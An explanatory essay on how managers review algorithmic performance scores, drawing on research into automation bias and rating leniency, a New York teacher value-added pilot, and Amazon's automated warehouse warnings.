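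A line manager lacks causal power if her correction arrives after the warning letter has gone out, or if the software restores the old score overnight. Sterz and colleagues call choices like these "pseudo-options" because they only seem to make a difference. In draft guidance summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK regulator expects a reviewer to act while she can still change the decision. Formal permission to change a score may not be enough if the manager's own boss treats every override as a sign of weakness. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) notes in its summary of EDPS guidance that reviewers should be able to act without fear of repercussions.

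A manager has epistemic access to a score when she can see the records behind it, understands the formula and knows the work. The managers at UnitedHealth who knew that computers were stuck in "idle" mode had this access but not the power to fix the fault. A manager who sees only the total lacks epistemic access, even if she can change any score.

A manager who reviews scores needs self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. A manager who has just confirmed 30 correct scores on a Friday afternoon may confirm the next one without reading it. Shorter review sessions could help, as could a rule against reviewing dismissals at the end of a shift.

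Fitting intentions are hardest to ensure when the manager has something to gain. If her bonus depends on her team's average score, she has a reason to raise low scores but no reason to look for missed cases. If she has to cut two jobs, she may have a reason to leave a wrong flag uncorrected. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one person has to choose the best candidates and also check that the system treats candidates fairly. A company can reduce the conflict by having someone outside the team review any score that could lead to dismissal.

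On one account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she can influence it, has access to the relevant information, and can control her own actions. It follows that a company can't pass the blame to a manager just by having her sign off on scores she can't check.

The four conditions are a philosophical proposal rather than an experimental result, and they are vague about how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues accept this vagueness because different systems need different degrees of oversight. The conditions are also meant to reduce risk, which is not quite the same as making scores accurate. A manager could meet all four to a reasonable degree and still misjudge a difficult file.

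### How many hours the reviews take

Time pressure can weaken both a manager's power to intervene and the knowledge she needs to do it well. Suppose a manager with a team of 20 reviews seven scores a week. Two have been flagged, three are close to the threshold, one has changed suddenly and one comes from the random sample. She spends 50 minutes on each score: 10 gathering records, 15 looking for errors, 15 talking to the worker, and 10 recalculating and writing her note.

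7 × 50 minutes = 350 minutes, or 5 hours and 50 minutes

Reviews would take about 15% of a manager's 40-hour week. In a company with 1,000 workers and 50 such managers, that adds up to about 292 hours a week, or roughly seven full-time jobs. If the company allowed each manager only two hours a week, she would have 17 minutes per score. She could check the arithmetic in that time, but she would probably have to skip the conversation in which the claims handler mentioned her training.

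She could save time by fully reviewing only the two flags and the random case, and spending ten minutes on each of the others unless she found something odd. That would take 3 hours and 10 minutes. The company could also reduce the number of flags by using four-week averages.

Software might make each review faster. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking the paperwork in court cases that a plaintiff can win because the other side hasn't responded. The tool cited the relevant passages for each legal requirement. It cut review time by 24% to 34% and reduced errors. The same saving would bring the manager's 5 hours and 50 minutes down to about four hours. But managers may save less time, because the handler's missing hours were not in the records, whereas a court file contains the passages a reviewer needs.

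### The temptation to do the work again

People who are good at a job often redo an automated assessment themselves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, saw this in four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience. A language model had graded two sets of 41 test answers, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its work, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

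Most of them nevertheless began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the model's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating, and discussed checking only some answers, such as those with no points or full points, unusual answers, and those where a harsh grade would make a student fail. Some preferred to check the easiest or most enjoyable answers, which is a poor way to find errors.

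An insurance manager would need more than a working week to audit all 90 of the handler's files and check the quality figure. Redoing the work gives an independent judgement, so it can be worthwhile for a few files in a serious case, but nobody can do it for a whole team every week.

The participants designed screens to keep themselves from returning to grading. Some removed the "accept" button for individual tests. One group proposed asking the AI to re-evaluate an answer with new instructions instead of changing the grade directly. The claims handler's manager did something similar by entering the missing hours and letting the software recalculate.

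One participant felt bad about taking points away from students, while another enjoyed saving them from an unfair fail. Managers may well feel the same about their staff, and look harder for people the system wrongly flagged than for problems it missed. The workshops help explain how people approach a review, but they didn't test whether the proposed screens made grading more accurate, and 12 participants are too few to show how common these reactions are.

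### Reporting faults that keep coming back

If six of a manager's last 20 reviews turned up unlogged training hours, the company needs to add a training code to its timesheet or take the hours from the calendar automatically. Correcting each score separately is a poor solution because workers on other teams probably have the same gap in their records, and many of them won't get a review.

The manager usually can't make that change herself. For this reason, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight covers single results, such as the claims handler's score. Systemic oversight involves looking for patterns across many results and changing the system. Compliance oversight involves enforcing legal and contractual duties. People in each layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, and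 they pass on problems they can't solve.

Gaube and colleagues describe an example in which software scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager gets a warning when the sound is poor or the transcript has many errors, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups. A compliance officer decides whether a reported problem concerns fairness, and can stop the scoring. In the insurance company, these roles might belong to the team leader, the analyst who maintains the formula and the data protection officer.

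Dividing the review between an analyst and a manager makes most sense for errors that the manager can't see, such as the programming mistake in Washington's teacher scores. An analyst might catch a mistake like that but wouldn't know that the claims handler had been training someone, so the company needs both, and a way for them to share what they find.

Gaube and colleagues used their template to describe who does what in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but they haven't shown that it reduces errors. In the hiring example, writing down the roles revealed that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. The insurance company could avoid this by naming one person to answer every report of a repeated fault by a fixed date and tell the manager who sent it what has changed.

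## Experiments on whether managers correct wrong scores

The claims handler's manager had an easy conversation ahead because her review cleared someone she thought well of. Telling the other handler that his flag would stand was harder. The experiment closest to the harder conversation is *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys (The Accounting Review, 2026).

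They asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate an invented employee using an algorithm that scored the employee's customer relationships. Some managers saw a high score and others a low one. Within each group, some managers could only use the score or ignore it. Others could make an output adjustment by changing the final score. The rest could make a process adjustment by changing how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback.

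About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it gave a high rating and about 42% when it gave a low one, according to *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, an account by UNSW BusinessThink, from the business school where Cheng and Humphreys work. Letting managers change the weights raised use of the low rating to 63%, about the same as for the high one, but letting them change the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating.

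Managers' reluctance to use a low rating was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, not with a considered view that the algorithm was flawed. The employee was fictional, so this worry could well be stronger when managers work alongside the person they have rated low. But they might also take more care over a rating that decides somebody's pay.

The failure of output adjustment is surprising because it had worked elsewhere. In the three forecasting studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. But forecasters usually have no personal reason to want a high number, whereas a manager has to explain a low rating to the employee. Changing the rating from 60 to 65 doesn't help her explain it if she doesn't know how the 60 was calculated.

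Lin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Managers used the low rating more when they felt they understood how the algorithm had reached it. Neither the time they spent experimenting with the algorithm nor a general sense of autonomy had the same effect. When the rating was high, the kind of adjustment made no difference, because managers accepted a result they liked without looking into it.

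### Using a score and correcting it

This experiment measured only whether managers used a rating, so a manager who ignored a wrong low rating counted the same as one who ignored a correct low rating. The rise from 42% to 63% shows that process adjustment made managers more willing to accept low ratings, but it can't show that they caught more errors.

Process adjustment may even have let some of them avoid the bad news less obviously. The claims handler's original score of 86.4 gave productivity a weight of 0.5. If her manager had cut that weight to 0.25 and divided the other 0.25 between quality and punctuality, where the handler scored 90% on both, the score would have been 88.2 and the flag would have disappeared. The manager could then have truthfully said she had used the algorithm, although she had learned nothing new about the handler's week. Entering four missing hours of training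 is also a process adjustment, but another manager can check whether the training took place, which isn't possible with a preference for a different weight. An employer that wants accurate scores should therefore let managers correct the inputs but keep the weights the same for everyone.

Moving a few sliders may also make managers feel that they understand a formula and trust its scores more, without making them any better at noticing that the software has counted approved leave as working time.

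The percentages are also rough. Two ratings and three kinds of adjustment make six groups, so an even split would put only about 40 managers in each. At that size, if six managers in a group had decided differently, the group's percentage would have changed by about 15 points. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, a 2022 conference abstract about the same experiment, directly compares the two kinds of adjustment and reports that managers were more willing to use a below-average rating if they could adjust the calculation than if they could adjust only the result.

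### Why supervisors give away points

Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, model a supervisor who sees part of a worker's output and has to rate it. She wants the rating to be accurate but also cares how the worker fares, so the model can explain leniency without assuming that supervisors are careless or confused.

Her first step is to form the best estimate of the worker's performance. A small sample may be lucky or unlucky, so she should place the worker somewhere between the sample result and the average for all workers:

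best estimate = (1 − *w*) × average + *w* × sample result

The weight *w* is *nV* / (*nV* + *E*), where *n* is the number of samples she sees, *V* is the variance of true performance between workers, and *E* is the variance that chance adds to one sample. If *V* and *E* are equal, one sample gets a weight of 1/2 and the average of four samples gets 4/5. If workers average 42.5% and this one got 30%, the best estimate of this worker's true performance is 36.25% when the 30% comes from one sample and 32.5% when it is the average of four.

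Her second step is to decide how far above that estimate to go. Each extra point gives the worker a bonus of *B* and some satisfaction *b*, and the supervisor values the worker's gain at a rate of *k*. So a point is worth *k*(*B* + *b*) to her. The cost of an inaccurate rating grows with the square of the error, which means that the first point above the estimate costs her little and each further point costs more. How fast the cost grows depends on her own concern for accuracy, *i*, and on any pay she gets for being accurate, *p*. She stops where another point would cost as much as it is worth:

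rating = best estimate + *k*(*B* + *b*) / (*i* + *p*)

Suppose a worker deserves 86 and the company requires 88. If *k*(*B* + *b*) is 3 and *i* + *p* is 1, the supervisor adds 3 points and the worker passes with 89. If the company pays the supervisor for accuracy, so that *i* + *p* rises to 2, the supervisor adds only 1.5 points and the worker fails with 87.5.

In this model, a supervisor gives every worker the same number of extra points. This doesn't change the ranking within her team, but it moves some workers over a fixed threshold, whether or not they belong there. It also makes comparisons between teams less reliable when supervisors differ in how much they care about workers. An employer that knew every supervisor added 3 points could subtract them, but not if one adds 1 and another adds 6.

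Kusterer and Sliwka tested the model in their typing experiment, in which 780 online workers typed and a second group rated them as supervisors. Six versions varied whether the rating set the worker's bonus, whether the supervisor earned money for accuracy, and whether she saw a small or large part of the worker's results. Most of the model's predictions held. Supervisors gave higher ratings for the same results when the rating set the worker's bonus, even though everyone was anonymous and would never meet. Paying supervisors for accuracy reduced this leniency.

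Bonuses also made the ratings less useful for predicting who had actually done well. An employer that uses the same rating to set pay and to find out who needs help will therefore tend to be worse at identifying who needs help. Kusterer and Sliwka cite an older meta-analysis by Jawahar and Williams that similarly found that ratings for pay rises or promotions were more lenient than ratings for research or feedback.

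Kusterer and Sliwka found that supervisors who saw more of a worker's results gave ratings that followed those results more closely but were not noticeably less lenient. This counts against a rival model by Golman and Bhatia, in which supervisors feel worse about giving an undeservedly low rating than an undeservedly high one. Such supervisors would raise ratings when unsure and should stop as they learned more. If the finding carries over to managers, a more detailed dashboard would help them tell workers apart but would do little to reduce their reluctance to give low scores.

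They also expected generous supervisors to be more lenient, but found no evidence that they were. They had measured generosity by asking each supervisor to divide money between herself and a randomly chosen worker. In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Kusterer and Sliwka (2022) report that supervisors classed as prosocial by this measure spent 28% more time on the rating than those classed as individualistic, and that their ratings tended to be more accurate. An employer would therefore be mistaken to look for indifferent reviewers, since someone who cares about the worker may also care about getting the rating right.

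The supervisors in this experiment rated people without seeing an algorithm's score. The experiment helps explain why a manager might want to raise a low score, but not how hard she would look for evidence before doing so.

### Good luck and bad luck

Managers can also be lenient in choosing which circumstances to consider. Bol and Smith (2011), in *Spillover Effects in Subjective Performance Evaluation*, found that supervisors made allowances when bad luck had lowered an employee's measured results but did not deduct points when good luck had raised them. The participants judged an invented case and, as Kusterer and Sliwka note of such studies, had no financial incentive to be accurate.

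One-sided correction can still increase the number of correct results. Of the two handlers whose weekly scores average 90 and 86, the better one falls below the threshold of 88 in 25% of weeks. A manager who could recognise bad luck perfectly would remove all these wrong flags. The weaker handler would still score above the threshold in 25% of weeks, because nobody would correct his good luck, but that is no more often than without the review.

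If a manager can't tell bad luck from poor work and blames a difficult week every time the weaker handler falls below 88, she will clear correct flags as well as wrong ones. One-sided correction is also unfair when employees compete for the same money. Suppose two handlers both deserve 88, but luck raises one's score to 91 and lowers the other's to 85. A manager who corrects only the low score leaves them at 91 and 88, so the lucky handler gets the larger bonus for equally good work.

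Competition for money may also stop managers from making corrections. *When should managers use discretion*, an overview on Bol's website, describes how managers with a shared bonus pool fear that raising one employee's pay will demotivate the colleagues who lose out. As a result, they are often least likely to use discretion where chance and other factors outside the employee's control affect the measures most, even though corrections could help most there. A manager who is generous when extra points take nothing from other employees may therefore leave a wrong score uncorrected when the points have to come from a colleague.

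### When people accept wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias, by contrast, suggest that people accept automated output too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias from aviation and other monitoring work: people act on wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the system has failed to flag. In an appraisal, a manager with this bias would leave wrong flags in place and fail to notice cases the system had missed.

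*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested how well professionals resist biased advice. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or discriminatory.

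The participants went against the AI almost half the time, but their disagreement had little to do with whether it was biased. If a reviewer rejects wrong scores and right scores at the same rate, *c* and *s* in the earlier formula are equal, and the condition *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s* reduces to *e* > 1/2. The review then improves accuracy only if more than half the original scores were wrong. An employer that looked only at how often the reviewer overrode the software would think the reviewer was being careful.

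Comparing overall rates could hide some resistance if the fair and the discriminatory AI gave the same recommendation for most applicants and differed in only a few cases. However, Gaudeul and colleagues also found that people tended to endorse suggestions that matched their own discriminatory preferences, especially when these favoured candidates like themselves. This suggests that their prejudices affected which advice they accepted. The participants did not manage the job applicants and borrowers they assessed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how managers treat people they work with every day.

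People can also intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If managers did the same with scores, *c* would be smaller than *s*, and their reviews would reduce accuracy even if half the scores were wrong.

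Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The same paper describes a study by Dell'Acqua of recruiters who used AI to assess CVs. Those with a better AI read the CVs less carefully and did worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. An employer could easily have the same problem when it improves its appraisal software. Suppose the old system gets 10 scores in 100 wrong and managers catch half of them, which leaves 5 errors. The new system gets only 6 wrong, but managers now trust it and catch one error in ten, which leaves 5.4. The total number of wrong scores could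 still fall if managers also changed fewer correct scores to wrong ones, so the employer would need to count both kinds of error.

The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also did slightly worse after seeing an AI's estimate, at least when deciding whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. This corrected 29 wrong answers but made 38 right ones wrong, a net loss of nine. Under time pressure, they didn't give up correct answers more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. They gave up a correct answer in 7% of all assessments, a much milder automation bias than the radiologists showed.

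Other people reject too much advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how often the general public and cadets at the US Military Academy, West Point, followed incorrect advice from an algorithm. The rate was 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. The cadets did not seem to have a similar advantage in accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The balance between the two errors also depends on how often the advice is right, because people can reject correct advice only when they receive it.

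People's existing beliefs about a worker can affect whether they follow advice more than whether it comes from a machine. *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* reports experiments in which people were more willing to follow a prediction about a teacher's performance when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants, held shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, people can learn to check some kinds of advice more carefully, though the experiment does not show how long this lasts or whether ordinary training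 would have the same effect.

### Whether adding a person improves the result

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government, and compared the oversight they call for with research on what people do. Green concluded that the vast majority of studies suggest people can't reliably perform this oversight. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because they give a false sense of security and shift the blame for a bad algorithm onto the junior employee who signs off its decisions.

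The experiments published since then mostly support him on reliability. But an unreliable reviewer can still improve a set of scores. The earlier condition for a useful review can be rearranged as

*e* > *s* / (*c* + *s*)

The EduPanel experts were not very reliable, disagreeing with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. Reversing every rating they disagreed with would still have improved the results if more than about 19% (0.10 / 0.54) of the ratings were wrong. If only 10% were wrong, it would have introduced more errors than it corrected. These experts fail Green's standard, but they might be useful to an employer with a poor scoring system.

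Green was also writing about government, where the person overseeing a bail or benefits decision usually has no lasting relationship with the person it affects. His evidence is therefore more relevant to automation bias than to managers' leniency towards their own teams.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people or AI working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for experiments with generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, using AI agents to find the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. The two collections hardly overlap, but their averages are similar.

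| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures are in standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, +0.53 means a randomly chosen result from people with AI would beat one from people alone about 65% of the time. The −0.35 means a result from people with AI would beat one from either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better, only about 40% of the time. So people usually do better with AI than without it, but on average the combination does worse than the stronger of the two alone.

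The relevant comparison depends on how an employer rates its staff now. If managers do it without software, the first row suggests that giving them a score could help. If software already produces the scores, an employer deciding whether to add a review has to compare the reviewed scores with the software's own. Most experiments didn't measure the AI alone, so they can't be used for that comparison. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis (less than 9%) included such a measurement.

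*Confirmation bias* (2025), in its summary of the 2024 analysis, reports that the loss occurred when people made decisions, while tasks in which they created content showed gains. When AI outperformed people, the combination typically did worse than the AI alone, and when people outperformed AI, the combination did better than either. The 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer figure of −0.35 does not support reading that result as a sign that people were learning to work with AI, though the two analyses included different kinds of AI.

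Either the software or the manager can be the better appraiser. In Kusterer and Sliwka's typing task, where the records contained everything relevant, a language model made smaller errors than people did, but a manager who asked about the claims handler's teaching would have known more than the software. It makes sense for managers to judge what the records leave out and for the software to do the arithmetic. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they were comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

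The newer analysis has weaknesses too. It checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, and it warns that the agents may have missed studies or copied figures wrongly. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out a problem with the whole field, which is that research on oversight consists largely of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Volunteers who spend 20 minutes checking an AI's answers don't have to face someone they have marked down, as managers do.

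*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) makes the right comparison for managing workers, between management by people, by an algorithm, and by an algorithm with human oversight. It covers digital labour platforms, where software assigns tasks and evaluates the people who do them. The preliminary findings are that adding oversight can improve decisions and increase workers' trust. This is the most favourable result for human review among these experiments, but it is too early to rely on it. An employer would want to know how large the improvement was, and whether the overseen algorithm beat both alternatives or only one. Trust also needs to be considered separately, because workers may trust a review that makes no difference to accuracy.

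### Accepting high scores and resisting low ones

In some of these experiments people accepted wrong advice, and in others they rejected advice they didn't like. These findings are compatible because the participants had different incentives. The radiologists had no reason to want a particular answer, and checking the suggestion took effort. The managers in Lin and colleagues' experiment had a reason to dislike a low rating, so they were less willing to use it.

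A manager who trusts the software accepts a high score, and so does a manager who wants to avoid an awkward conversation. Missed cases are therefore especially hard to correct, since almost nothing prompts a manager to look for them. For a low score, the two tendencies conflict. A busy manager who barely knows the worker may let a wrong flag stand, while a manager who likes the worker may remove a correct flag. A manager who has to cut jobs may even prefer the low score.

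To estimate roughly how much this could matter, take the company with 1,000 workers, whose software flags 80% of those below the standard and 5% of the rest. Suppose managers accept every result without a flag and keep either 63% or 42% of the flags, whether or not the flags are right. The 63% and 42%, used here only as an illustration, are the shares of managers who used a low rating with and without process adjustment.

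| Workers below the standard | Flags kept | Wrong flags | Missed cases | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| 50 | 63% | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| 50 | 42% | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| 200 | 100% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 200 | 63% | 25 | 99 | 124 |
| 200 | 42% | 17 | 133 | 150 |

With 50 workers below the standard, the managers reduce the total number of errors without checking anything, because more than half the flags are wrong. Keeping fewer flags reduces errors slightly more. But when managers keep 42% of the flags, the company overlooks 33 of the 50 people who need help or a warning, compared with 10 before the review. With 200 workers below the standard, most flags are right, and the same behaviour nearly doubles the number of errors.

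Managers in both companies override 58% of the flags, so an employer could not tell from the override rate which of the two companies it was. To find out, it would have to compare samples of both the overridden and the kept flags with a reference assessment.

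## What workplace records show about managers and automated scores

The best evidence on what managers do with scores for people they have supervised for years comes from New York City, where school principals received statistical estimates of their own teachers' performance. Experiments with invented employees can't show this.

Rockoff, Staiger and colleagues (2012), in *Information and Employee Evaluation*, studied a pilot programme that New York City's education department ran in 2007 and 2008. The department invited just over 1,000 principals to take part, and 223 of the volunteers completed a first survey in time, rating their teachers from 1 (very poor) to 6 (exceptional). Of these principals, 112 were randomly chosen to receive reports on their teachers, and the other 111 received none that year. Both groups rated the same teachers again at the end of the school year.

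The reports gave value-added estimates like those Washington used, each with a 95% confidence interval. In one sample report, a teacher's latest year of English teaching ranked ahead of about 76% of teachers in the city, with a range from 56% to 97%.

Most principals thought they already knew what the reports would show, and more than three-quarters were very sure that they could tell their stronger teachers from their weaker ones. But the correlation between their first ratings and the estimates was only about 0.24. At that level, the two would rank a random pair of teachers in the same order about 58% of the time.

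### How far the principals changed their ratings

Suppose a principal gave two teachers the same rating in the first survey, but one had a value-added estimate one standard deviation higher than the other's. In the group chosen for reports, the teacher with the higher estimate was rated 0.126 standard deviations higher in the second survey, or about a seventh of a point on the six-point scale. In the comparison group, the gap was 0.019 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

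The principals therefore used the estimates but relied much more on what they already thought. The reports probably had a somewhat larger effect on those who read them, because 16 of the 112 principals skipped the training and never got a report, and another 13 said they hadn't looked at theirs.

Rockoff and colleagues compared this behaviour with a standard model of how someone should combine two uncertain pieces of information. Each piece gets a weight equal to its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

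new belief = (*h*₀ × old belief + *h*ᵥ × estimate) / (*h*₀ + *h*ᵥ)

Here *h*₀ is the precision of the manager's own belief and *h*ᵥ is the precision of the estimate. (The full model has a third term for what she observes during the year.) Suppose a manager believes that a claims handler's true average is 92, with a standard error of 2 points, and the software reports 84, with a standard error of 4. Her own belief should get four times the weight of the software's estimate, so she should settle on 90.4. If more data brought the software's standard error down to 2, she should settle on 88.

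The principals who received reports tended to give an estimate more weight when its confidence interval was narrow, and less when they had supervised the teacher for longer. Neither pattern was clear in the comparison group. The evidence is not conclusive, since chance alone would produce a difference between the groups at least this large about 6% of the time for the first pattern and 15% for the second.

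This result is more encouraging than that of the hiring and lending experiment, in which professionals followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often. Managers who discount the least reliable scores should correct more wrong scores for every right one they spoil. But the principals could see the uncertainty of each estimate and had received training on it. A manager who sees only "86.4" has to guess how reliable it is. A narrow interval also rules out only chance error, so it would not have helped with a fault like the programming mistake in Washington.

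The reports changed how principals rated maths teachers but had no detectable effect on how they rated English teachers. Rockoff and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Pupils took the English test in January, which made it harder to tell which year's teacher deserved the credit, and principals may have felt more confident judging English lessons themselves.

### What happened to teachers and pupils

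In schools chosen for reports, a teacher whose estimate was one standard deviation lower was 2.6 percentage points more likely to leave, compared with 0.1 points in the other schools. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but it was clearer for maths teachers. Among maths teachers with the same first rating from their principal, those with a lower estimate were 3.1 points more likely to leave in the schools chosen for reports and 0.5 points less likely to leave in the other schools.

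The city's records don't distinguish dismissals from resignations, and the department had told principals not to use the reports for formal evaluation. But the changes in departures followed the changes in ratings, appearing in maths and not in English, which suggests that principals acted on their new opinions.

In the next school year, pupils' progress in maths was 0.028 standard deviations greater in the report group, but this difference could be due to chance. Among pupils whose teachers had been in the pilot throughout, the difference was 0.053 and less likely to be due to chance. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. There was no significant change in English.

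Rockoff and colleagues estimate that the departures alone would have raised maths scores by less than 0.01 standard deviations. So unless the gain was due to chance, most of it must have come from other uses of the information, such as reassigning teachers to different classes or changing how they taught. The true effect may have been larger, because the comparison principals also got reports a few weeks before the tests began.

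In the same analysis, both the principals' first ratings and the value-added estimates helped predict how much pupils would later learn. This is some evidence that a manager may know something the score doesn't capture.

| Difference between two teachers | Extra progress in maths | Extra progress in English |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's rating one standard deviation higher, same estimate | 0.054 | 0.069 |
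| Estimate one standard deviation higher, same rating | 0.074 | 0.046 |

The extra progress is measured in standard deviations of pupils' test scores. The reports and the principals' ratings each contained information that the other lacked, so combining them should predict better than either alone. In English, where the principals made little use of the reports, their own ratings predicted better than the reports did, so their caution may have been justified.

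Some of this could reflect how schools assign pupils, if highly rated teachers also get classes that would have improved anyway. Test results are also an incomplete measure of good teaching, and they leave out many of the same things as the estimates.

### Amazon's automatic warnings

The New York principals had to form an opinion whether or not they looked at the report. In Amazon's US warehouses, a warning could go out unless a manager stopped it.

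On 4 September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise, about a complaint over a dismissal at a warehouse in Baltimore. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, the lawyer wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations for quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". The Verge, a technology news site, obtained the letter and published its contents.

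The lawyer did describe a role for managers, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. The system measured "time off task", the periods when a worker was away from the job, and managers went round each day to ask about absences such as toilet breaks. A manager who was satisfied with the answer could stop a warning. After several warnings, the system automatically fired the worker.

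Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed employees. It said the lawyer had been wrong about the system's power to make decisions, and that it was trying to correct the record with the agency. Supervisors could override the process, Amazon said, according to the technology news outlet Technical.ly. The company also said it retrained workers in the bottom 5% who were missing their targets, and that dismissals had fallen over the previous two years.

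Both accounts may reflect their purpose. A lawyer defending a dismissal has reason to emphasise that no supervisor singled the worker out, while a company facing headlines about automated firings has reason to emphasise its managers' role. But in both accounts a manager could intervene at some point, so what matters in practice is how often managers did.

The published figures don't show how often managers overrode the system's dismissal decisions. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore site for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of the workforce. If managers had stopped another 300 dismissals, they would have overridden half of the system's decisions, compared with about 5% if they had stopped 15.

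### Disciplinary notices at three warehouses

A later case before the same agency produced figures for three more warehouses. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) reports the number of "disciplines", Amazon's term for warnings, suspensions and dismissals, in the year to April 2020. The last column is the number of disciplines divided by the number of workers.

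| Warehouse | Notices | Workers | Notices per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staten Island, New York | more than 13,000 | about 5,300 | 2.5 |
| Robbinsville, New Jersey | more than 15,000 | about 4,200 | 3.6 |
| North Haven, Connecticut | more than 5,000 | about 4,800 | 1.0 |

These rates are approximate. The worker counts for Robbinsville and North Haven date from December 2020, eight months after the year ended. If a warehouse replaced many workers during the year, more people shared the notices than the table suggests. Some workers also received several notices, so an average of 1.0 doesn't mean everyone got one.

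Robbinsville issued more than three times as many notices per worker as North Haven. More forgiving managers at North Haven could explain the difference, but so could different kinds of work, easier targets or better attendance. The totals also include notices that don't come from a productivity system. At North Haven, a manager e-mailed the personnel department three times to get a worker disciplined for swearing, after the two argued about why the worker had left his post.

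A more basic problem is that the figures count only the notices Amazon issued. A rate of 2.5 per worker could equally come from a system that generated 2.6 warnings per worker and managers who let nearly all of them through, or from a system that generated 10 and managers who cancelled three-quarters of them.

### Four errors in 15,800 picks

The court papers also contained more than 600 individual notices from 2015 to 2021, some of them positive. Reuters could not tell whether they were typical, but they show the kinds of results a manager could be asked to act on.

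Amazon wrote up a New York City warehouse worker for making four errors in one week in spring 2019, when the worker picked more than 15,800 items correctly. The error rate was 0.025%. The 95% confidence interval for the worker's true rate runs from about 0.007% to 0.065%, or from one error in 14,500 items to one in 1,500. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only four errors.

If errors are independent of each other, another worker who averages two a week at the same volume would still make four or more in about one week in seven. A manager could reduce the uncertainty by looking at a longer period. Sixteen errors over four weeks at that volume would give the same rate of 0.025%, but with a range of about 0.014% to 0.041%.

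Whether the worker deserved a write-up also depends on the standard. Even at the top of the one-week range, more than 99.9% of the items would be right. A manager who thinks this is good enough disagrees with the company's standard, and rechecking the count won't resolve that disagreement.

Other notices also followed small shortfalls. A worker in Carteret, New Jersey, had beaten the target for weeks. When his rate fell to 164 items an hour, about 94% of the target, management warned him that he could lose his job. Another worker at the same site received a reprimand at 2:57 a.m. for being off task for six minutes earlier in the shift. In Amazon's French warehouses, the idle-time signal began only after ten minutes.

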